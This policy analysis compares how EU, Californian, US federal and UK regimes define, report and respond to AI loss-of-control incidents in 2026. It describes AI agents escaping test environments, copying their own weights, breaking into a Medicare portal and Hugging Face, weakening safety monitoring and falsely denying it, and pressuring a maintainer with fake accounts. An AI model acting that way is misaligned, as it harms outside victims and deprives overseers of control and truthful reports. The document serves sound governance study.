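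The report also goes to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, so labelling the case "cybersecurity" does not change which body receives it. The first report must describe the chain of events and the model's involvement. The company then has up to 60 days after resolving the incident to send a full analysis of the cause, including the inputs the model received. From that analysis, officials should be able to tell whether anyone instructed the model to copy itself, which a count of incidents by category would not show.

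Covering theft and self-copying in the same commitment does more harm in one of the Code's exemptions. A company need not follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. That makes sense for theft, because criminals gain little by stealing a model weaker than one they can download for free. It makes less sense for self-copying, because the weaker private model may tend to copy itself even if the public one does not. The security commitment includes restricted environments intended to prevent self-copying, so the exemption could remove them from a model that needs them. The company would still have to reduce loss-of-control risk under its separate safety commitment.

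### Harm decides what counts as an incident

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, regardless of intent. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The US definition of a control incident, by contrast, depends on who gave the instruction and does not require outside harm.

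The table applies both definitions to four events. The answers in the EU column are likely readings, because they depend largely on how severe the harm is.

| Event | Serious incident under the EU Act | US control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal orders an agent to steal patient records | Probably | No |
| An agent steals patient records unasked | Probably | Yes |
| An agent escapes a test environment unasked, and staff stop it before it does any damage | Probably not | Yes, if significant |
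| A model copies out its own weights unasked, with no other harm | Unclear | Yes |

The EU approach suits the hospital, whose patients need protection whatever the cause, and the developer can't avoid reporting by blaming an attacker. The approach is weaker in the third row, where a model escapes but harms nobody. Such an escape is a warning about the model, and officials would want to hear about it before the next one does damage. The Code requires signatories to consider such near misses when they update their own assessments and to include any patterns they find in their incident reports, but neither duty requires them to report an individual near miss when it happens.

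A model that copies its own weights is the hardest case. The Code treats this as a cybersecurity breach that companies must report within five days, but the Act's categories of harm do not include cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other interpretation, so a company could argue that copied weights alone are not a serious incident. The Commission could answer that losing control of such valuable weights is serious harm to property. That argument would work well if a competitor stole the weights, but it is weaker if the model copied them to another server and the owner still has the original.

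In 2026 this uncertainty became a practical problem. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on an incident in May in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But the company filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

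*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, so even an unclear duty to report is unusual. The Commission has also published a reporting template for systemic-risk models and tells companies that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This assurance should make companies slightly more willing to report embarrassing accidents.

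### Models and bodies outside the AI Office's reach

The largest gap concerns models that a company has not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Its definition of a provider also refers to companies that put a model on the market. Together, these definitions could exempt an unreleased model from the duties on testing, security and incident reports, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis, argued.

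That matters for loss of control because companies usually test their newest models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the hacking. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

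The Code is more demanding on this point. It commits signatories to managing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to proceeding with development only if the risk is acceptable (Samwald et al.). A signatory that ignored its unreleased models would break this commitment. But the Code is voluntary and is meant to help companies comply with the Act. If the Act does not cover a model, the Office might be unable to fine a company for failing to apply the Code to it. The October investigation could show how far the Commission is willing to press the broader reading.

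This gap affects misuse less. Criminals outside a company can rarely use a model before its release unless they steal it, but a misaligned model can do harm as soon as its developer gives it tools. A company that kept its strongest model for its own staff could remain in the exempt stage indefinitely.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers incidents involving high-risk systems. Providers must report these incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. An agent that sends out invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the break-in would reach an AI regulator only if the underlying model's developer reported it. If the same company sold the hospital a high-risk system that failed, the national authority would handle the case. Because of the Omnibus delay, this reporting route may not work fully until December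 2027.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, mainly has a supporting role. Agence Europe reported that it assists the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and that Anthropic offered ENISA access to the Mythos model. ENISA could help officials understand how an AI agent broke into a network, but the developer and the AI Office would still be responsible for changing the model's tendency to do so.

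The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This is nearly the reverse of Biden's memorandum, which gave national security agencies its clearest duties on unintended harm. If a European army lost control of an autonomous military system, it would have to rely on its own government's rules.

### What the heading achieves, and what it lacks

The EU is the best evidence so far that a heading in a risk list can influence who deals with misalignment. The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks, but if the Code had not named loss of control, a developer could have argued that it was too speculative to count, much as NIST left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile. Signatories gave up that argument in 2025, a year before the widely reported escapes. In July 2026, the Commission again listed loss of control among the systemic risks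 that the new rules cover, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

The heading had an effect because the Act also attached legal duties to systemic risks, including a duty on companies to submit reports, and because the drafters included people such as Bengio who already took loss of control seriously.

Critics doubt that the duties will mean much without enough people to enforce them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several groups that called for firm enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement. She thought they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and warned them not to neglect loss of control merely because there had been no visible "warning shot". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in as "silence". That was somewhat unfair,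 since Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that they were talking to both companies.

In reply to the point about staff, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. If the safety team divided its work equally among the four specified risks, each would get fewer than ten people. Those people would have to check the tests of every major developer, most of which have far larger research teams. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, some of whom may work on other parts of the Act.

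The Commission has also proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which would increase the Office's staff by about a quarter but depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission says it has already built the structures and skills it needs to use its powers, and its year of talks with developers gave officials a chance to learn how the companies test their models. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the Office was unprepared, but it is less convincing on independent testing, because an official can read a company's evaluation without being able to repeat it.

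## California's SB 53 and the bills in Congress

Some American legislators included loss of control in legislation well before AI agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on loss of control in Congress the same year. This timing is evidence against the idea that lawmakers add AI accidents to a list only after accidents have harmed people.

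SB 53 makes developers report serious incidents, as the EU does. But the state office that receives the reports cannot inspect a model or take it off the market. Congress spent much of 2026 debating whether to give a federal department those powers.

### Which provisions need a human wrongdoer

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same number as the main threshold in Biden's order. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of the three ways listed in the table. Developers must report four kinds of events, which the law calls *critical safety incidents*.

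| Definition | What it covers | Does it need a human wrongdoer? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | In practice, yes |
| Catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | No, though a criminal could launch the agent |
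| Catastrophic risk | Evading the control of the developer or user | No |
| Critical safety incident | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No, since the model could copy itself |
| Critical safety incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Depends on the risk |
| Critical safety incident | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No |
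| Critical safety incident | A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | No |

The deception provision excludes tests designed to elicit deception. Only the weapons provision clearly depends on a person who means harm, so SB 53's list combines accidents with misuse but leans towards accidents. Its comparison of AI conduct with human crimes is awkward because murder and theft require intent. A court would have to decide either that an AI system can have something like intent, or that its outward conduct is enough without it.

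The death-or-injury requirement excludes many accidents. If the billing agent copied the hospital's records without instructions and no patient came to harm, its developer would probably have nothing to report. If the break-in also disrupted a ventilator and injured one patient, the developer would have to report it, but only if the event counted as loss of control, which SB 53 doesn't define. The deception provision doesn't require injury, but it covers only deception of the developer, so it wouldn't apply if the agent hid its actions only from the billing company or the hospital.

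### Why an emergency office receives the reports

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a new state agency called the Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 instead uses the existing Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. The office already works with police, fire services and hospitals, and it can start helping before it knows who caused an emergency. That suits AI incidents whose cause is unclear at first, but the office is less obviously suited to working out why a model ignores its instructions.

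Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Under the statute, urgent reports go to whichever law enforcement or public safety agency is appropriate for the incident, so the emergency office might not be the first to receive them.

*SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents, so the hospital would not have to wait for a developer to do so. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Large developers must also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This gives California some information about unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

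The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but it cannot order a company to retrain a model or switch it off. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that, for example, fail to report an incident or follow their own published safety framework. An accident isn't in itself a violation. So SB 53 gives the office part of a risk owner's job, receiving warnings, and leaves the developer to decide what to do about the model.

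The public cannot use California's records law to obtain the incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The first summary was not yet due in early December 2026. A low count would not prove much, because an escape that injured nobody might never be included. The summary will be more useful if the office counts thefts of model weights separately from cases where a model copied itself.

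In November 2026, a report that Newsom commissioned proposed stronger powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists among its proposals emergency shutdown orders, independent monitors in AI laboratories and authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. If California adopts them, it will have a body that can stop a dangerous model, in addition to one that receives reports about it.

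### How the federal bills define the danger

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a much broader definition than California's. In the text that Stix and colleagues reproduce, a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- breaks rules set by its designers or operators
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
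- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals different from the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

On a natural reading, the condition about harm applies only to the last item. A chatbot that answered in French after its operator told it to use English would therefore qualify. So would the hijacked billing agent, because it breaks the company's rules even though an attacker directed it. The federal definition of a control incident excludes the hijacked agent.

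This breadth would be a serious problem in a reporting law, since companies would have to file huge numbers of trivial reports. The senators instead use the definition to require the Energy Department to evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are, and the department could concentrate on severe ones. To estimate likelihood, it would also need evidence about what models do without being asked. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to join the department's testing programme before putting a model on the market.

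Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House on 23 July 2026. It copies much of SB 53's wording but counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even without an injury. Their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had already dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill put deception back, so the drafters evidently considered the two conditions separately.

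The July text did not define loss of control either. A developer could apply the term only to cases that are nearly impossible to reverse, and so exclude an agent it had stopped after two days. The text also required developers to check whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, but not how often the model uses that capability without being asked. Outside assessors could have chosen to check this.

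The assessors would have applied a cost-benefit test to the largest developers, accepting their safeguards if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to an accident that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. At a 3% chance, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%. The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. A hospital's patients, for example, may get little of the benefit.

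Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. She added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, which suggests that the drafters were responding to new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The newer bills name loss of control and differ mainly in what the government could do about it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day and a discussion draft in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the billing agent broke in unasked, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer without finding a criminal. The hijacked agent is harder to classify because the attacker intended the break-in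 but the developer did not.

The draft would also let the government's testing centre require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These requirements would be aimed at preventing loss of control during development.

### Owners, powers and money

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Like the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, is more modest. It would write the existing testing centre into law and fund it with up to $20 million, Transformer reported.

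| Bill | Owner | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Compulsory testing before a model reaches the market | Introduced in 2025, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in Commerce | Oversight through independent verifiers; power to block models | Released 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Approval before release; independent verifiers | Introduced 3 December |
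| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | Safety standards, government testers inside companies, power to block models | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Existing testing centre in Commerce | Legal footing for current work; no power to order changes | Marked up in committee in June |

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so the tests would cover new models that a company's own staff rely on first. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties, incident reporting and targeted emergency authority. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues thought this was the bill's biggest weakness.

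Funding is a weakness of the FRONTIER Act. In July its sponsors proposed an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would write rules, receive incident reports and license verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Yet the bill introduced this position only in its definitions. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill has no section creating an office for this official and never mentions the existing testing centre. The earlier discussion draft had authorised $100 million for that centre.

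The difference between $20 million and $100 million in funding could determine what a regulator measures. Commenting on another proposal for compulsory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a requirement is only as effective as the testing centre's capacity allows. An office that can barely run the cyber and biology tests for each new model would probably postpone propensity tests, which need many more trials.

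None of these bills was close to passing. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus and a president who still opposed regulation. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Eleven other AI measures had cleared House committees over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced his, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

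### Commerce, Energy or a security department

Commerce has the strongest claim to the work in terms of speed, because it already has the testing centre, staff who understand misalignment and working agreements with the leading companies. Moving the work elsewhere would take months, and some of the staff might leave. A civilian department can also publish more of its findings than an intelligence agency can, and hospitals and insurers need access to them.

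The main argument against Commerce is that it exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with safety. Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee had considered another department for this reason. A commerce secretary who delayed a leading American model would be restricting an industry the department is supposed to help. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or to a separate agency within it, but the conflict would remain in both cases.

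The Department of Energy has national security laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with nuclear weapons, where the same organisation must guard against both theft and accidents. It is used to handling secrets and, unlike Commerce, has no general duty to promote business. But it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would not be fully impartial. Under Biden, the department listed unintended AI failure under a separate heading but was not told to test for it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would correct that by making it part of the department's job to evaluate loss of control.

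Legislators have also discussed the War and State departments, because they know about military uses and diplomacy. An agent that copied itself to servers in several countries would need a diplomatic response, and the armed forces have strong reasons to study systems that disobey orders. But neither department normally deals with an American billing company. A department that works mainly against foreign adversaries might also suspect a foreign adversary when none is involved, and its secrecy could keep a hospital from learning how the agent got in.

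All three of the newest bills assign the work to Commerce. The choice of agency for misalignment should probably depend mainly on which one can demand changes to a model and run long propensity tests on it. The SAFE AI Act would give Commerce that access, so the case for moving the work to Energy is weaker if such a bill passes and stronger if the centre remains voluntary and small.

### One owner or one for each cause

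Another dispute is whether one body should be responsible for every danger from advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the fullest version of such a body, a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, in a bill that would also permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

The best argument for making one agency responsible for all these harms is that the same model can cause them. A model that can find software flaws is useful to criminals, and it is also more dangerous if it breaks into systems without being asked. One team with access to the model can measure both its skill and its tendency to use that skill unprompted. If testers find both problems, a single regulator can delay the release once for both. Separate departments might each examine part of the evidence and conclude that the remaining danger was another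 department's responsibility.

The best argument for dividing the work among agencies is expertise. Assessing a biological weapon requires biologists and sometimes classified data, which specialist agencies already have. Dividing the work also limits the damage if one agency fails. But no agency specialises in loss of control, so a plan that assigns each danger to the agency with the relevant expertise would leave it out unless Congress made an agency responsible for it.

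Some proposals fall between the two. The July FRONTIER Act would have put one official in charge but let expert panels on specific catastrophic risks advise on licensing verifiers. A bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Its definition of a frontier model resembles the one in Biden's order but omits that order's examples, including evasion of human control.

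A lead regulator with specialist advisers seems the better arrangement for misalignment. It would give the hospital and the developer one place to report, and biologists could still judge biological evidence. But a single captured or underfunded regulator could neglect every danger at once.

### Would the regulator serve the industry?

Critics of new AI rules often warn of *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large companies can afford lawyers, help write the rules and supply most of the experts. Rules that are expensive to follow may then keep smaller competitors out.

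Some evidence supports the worry. Signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement, quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". A month earlier, Hashim (2026) had argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft bill from the company was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Congress passed something like that draft, a new regulator could reassure the public while doing little to protect it.

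FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check companies' safety work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that supports this model, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, competition could also reward leniency.

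The July FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could lose their licences if models they had approved failed to meet the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology offers a simpler alternative, government testing, which could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading laboratories. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, but they would still work inside the companies every day, and some might hope for jobs there.

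The complaint about small competitors is weaker, because the July bill's main duties applied only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The thresholds would reassure start-ups, but they could also exempt a cheaply trained model with a strong tendency to exceed its instructions.

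Supporters of a statute can also reply that companies already influence the government without one, as business leaders did when the administration restricted models in 2026. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that a federal framework should replace such ad hoc decisions, which gave the affected company no due process. He considered the Great American AI Act the best proposal yet but opposed it as written because it would have overridden too many state laws.

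The newest bills address that last objection by leaving stronger state laws in force. If a federal regulator became too friendly with developers, California could still issue its own shutdown orders, provided its legislature had authorized them. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would add another check, because a hospital could sue over a break-in that no one had asked the model to carry out, even if the regulator had approved the model.

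## Who responded when AI agents acted without instruction in 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills when AI agents began acting against outside organisations without instruction in 2026, so agencies could respond only with the powers and procedures they already had. If no agency's mandate covers loss of control, we would expect either that no agency responded to these incidents or that agencies treated them as some other problem.

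### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then early on 19 June 2026 broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

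The breach closely resembles the invented case of the billing agent, except that the real agent worked inside its developer's company and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew or acted | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
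| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, two national cybersecurity bodies and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Australia's central authorities learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of those days. Its security team found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which partly explains the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the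 United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

The other nine days had a more ordinary cause. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent its email to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The security team then handled it like any other tip, checking whether the flaw was real and starting to fix it. OpenAI also disclosed in the email that one of its models had already used the flaw to read files, so the team's usual process, though reasonable for a researcher's report of a weakness, was not enough here.

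The label therefore affected who heard about the breach first. Staff at Australia's AI Safety Institute, who would have had reason to ask why the agent broke in and whether it might do so again, learned of it at about the same time as the prime minister's office. Once senior officials knew, the response quickly grew beyond repairing the portal, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

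Treating the incident as a data breach would have achieved little. Australian privacy law requires notification when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patient records. Criminal law also fits poorly, because hacking offences generally require that a person intended the access. The law firm Sparke Helmore examined how both kinds of law might apply to AI and called these incidents "a new and evolving category of cyber risk".

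### What American law required of OpenAI

No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, or any American agency, about the Medicare breach. California's SB 53 came closest, but most of its reporting categories depend on death, injury or a catastrophic risk. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that California officials said even the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The Medicare breach would presumably not have met it either, so the state's Office of Emergency Services had no reason to expect a report.

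The other American rules did not fit the breach either. CISA's unfinished reporting rule was aimed at the victims of intrusions, and the voluntary guidance on control incidents came out four months after the breach. If the portal had been in Europe, the EU's reporting rules might have given officials earlier notice, though those rules may not cover an agent running on an unreleased model.

Fortune reported that, by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases on 20 October in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

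Those two cases had no outside victim who could have alerted the authorities. Yet the false denial may come closer to California's reporting threshold than the Medicare breach does, because SB 53's deception provision does not require an injury. California law could therefore require a report of a false statement made inside OpenAI but not of a breach of a foreign government's health portal. OpenAI could still dispute that the denial materially increased catastrophic risk.

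### The British institute's own incident

In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the models' maximum capability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

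The institute was measuring the models' capabilities when it happened to find a tendency to take unsanctioned actions. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such an action, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the models do so in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. The runs were also not independent, since some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online.

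| Date in 2026 | Who knew or acted |
|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Agents act against real people and organisations |
| 28 July | The institute's security team notices unusual data transfers, and staff stop the tests within an hour |
| 3 August | The institute tells OpenAI |
| August | It tells GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and then the public |
| 7 September | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reports to Parliament |
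| 1 October | The institute announces that it can resume most of its testing |
| 13 October | MPs question the institute and senior officials |
| 23 October | The institute publishes an investigation of the model's behaviour |

The institute also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the day it discovered the problem, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI gives the date as 3 August. It promised clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents during outside testing.

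British law did not require anyone to report AI incidents. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether he thought them adequate. GitHub may have had the clearest rule to apply, since it confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service.

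### A security incident, then an alignment failure

AISI first declared a "security incident", a label that gave staff a procedure to follow immediately. They isolated machines, disabled internal access to the most capable models and reviewed every run. The later changes also mostly concerned security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a reassessment of how staff design tests.

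Those measures make the next agent less likely to reach outsiders, but they do not explain why Mythos 5 attacked them. The institute had said from the start that it would also examine the incident as an alignment problem, and it published the results in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the evaluation in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

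That finding weakens the most obvious excuse, that the model mistook real people for part of an exercise. It also means that a test in a perfectly sealed environment can reveal a problem that matters outside it. Järviniemi and colleagues advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, so fixing Mythos 5 alone would not be enough.

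Ministers mostly continued to treat such incidents as a security matter. Narayan told Parliament that the government would consider changing its cybersecurity framework, a forthcoming code of practice and the NCSC's technical guidance, using evidence from the institute. He also described £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the government's capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. This is a rare case of money set aside for AI accidents, although he did not say how it would be split between the two programmes.

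Narayan argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. He also reported that every affected organisation had met its jurisdiction's cybersecurity standards. If both statements are right, the missing precautions were mainly ones that those running the agents could have taken. Stricter rules for hospitals and other potential victims, the main subject of Britain's cybersecurity bill, would then address the smaller part of the problem.

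### Who reviewed the institute

The institute assesses loss of control for the British government, and in July it was also the operator whose agents had exceeded their limits. It investigated itself, published the findings and then advised ministers on how to handle such incidents.

| Reviewer | What it contributed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | Technical report in August and alignment investigation in October | It was reviewing its own test |
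| NCSC | Advice and support for the security changes | It helped the institute, but had no announced role as an independent investigator |
| Anthropic | A separate analysis of the model's alignment | It had made the model |
| METR, a US evaluation group | An independent review that the institute planned in August | The two had not yet settled its scope |
| Commons business committee | Public questioning in October | It had no means of examining the model itself |

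METR does not appear to have published such a review by early December. It had already done similar work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from another research group spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact material. The institute's incident may not have received even that limited independent scrutiny.

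The institute disclosed its own mistakes in unusual detail, which counts in its favour. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It could have blamed the model alone to protect its reputation. Still, the institute could choose which questions it answered, and it needed continued access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described it as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

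A future reporting law could easily leave this gap open by binding only AI developers, since the institute would remain exempt when it tested companies' models. Requiring whoever operates the agent to report would cover the institute, but somebody outside it would still have to receive the report. The Cabinet Office would be an awkward recipient because it took over the institute in July.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

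The most forceful American response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and has no special responsibility for AI accidents. The FTC opened its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation became public at the end of September, when the companies were under scrutiny for incidents they had not previously disclosed.

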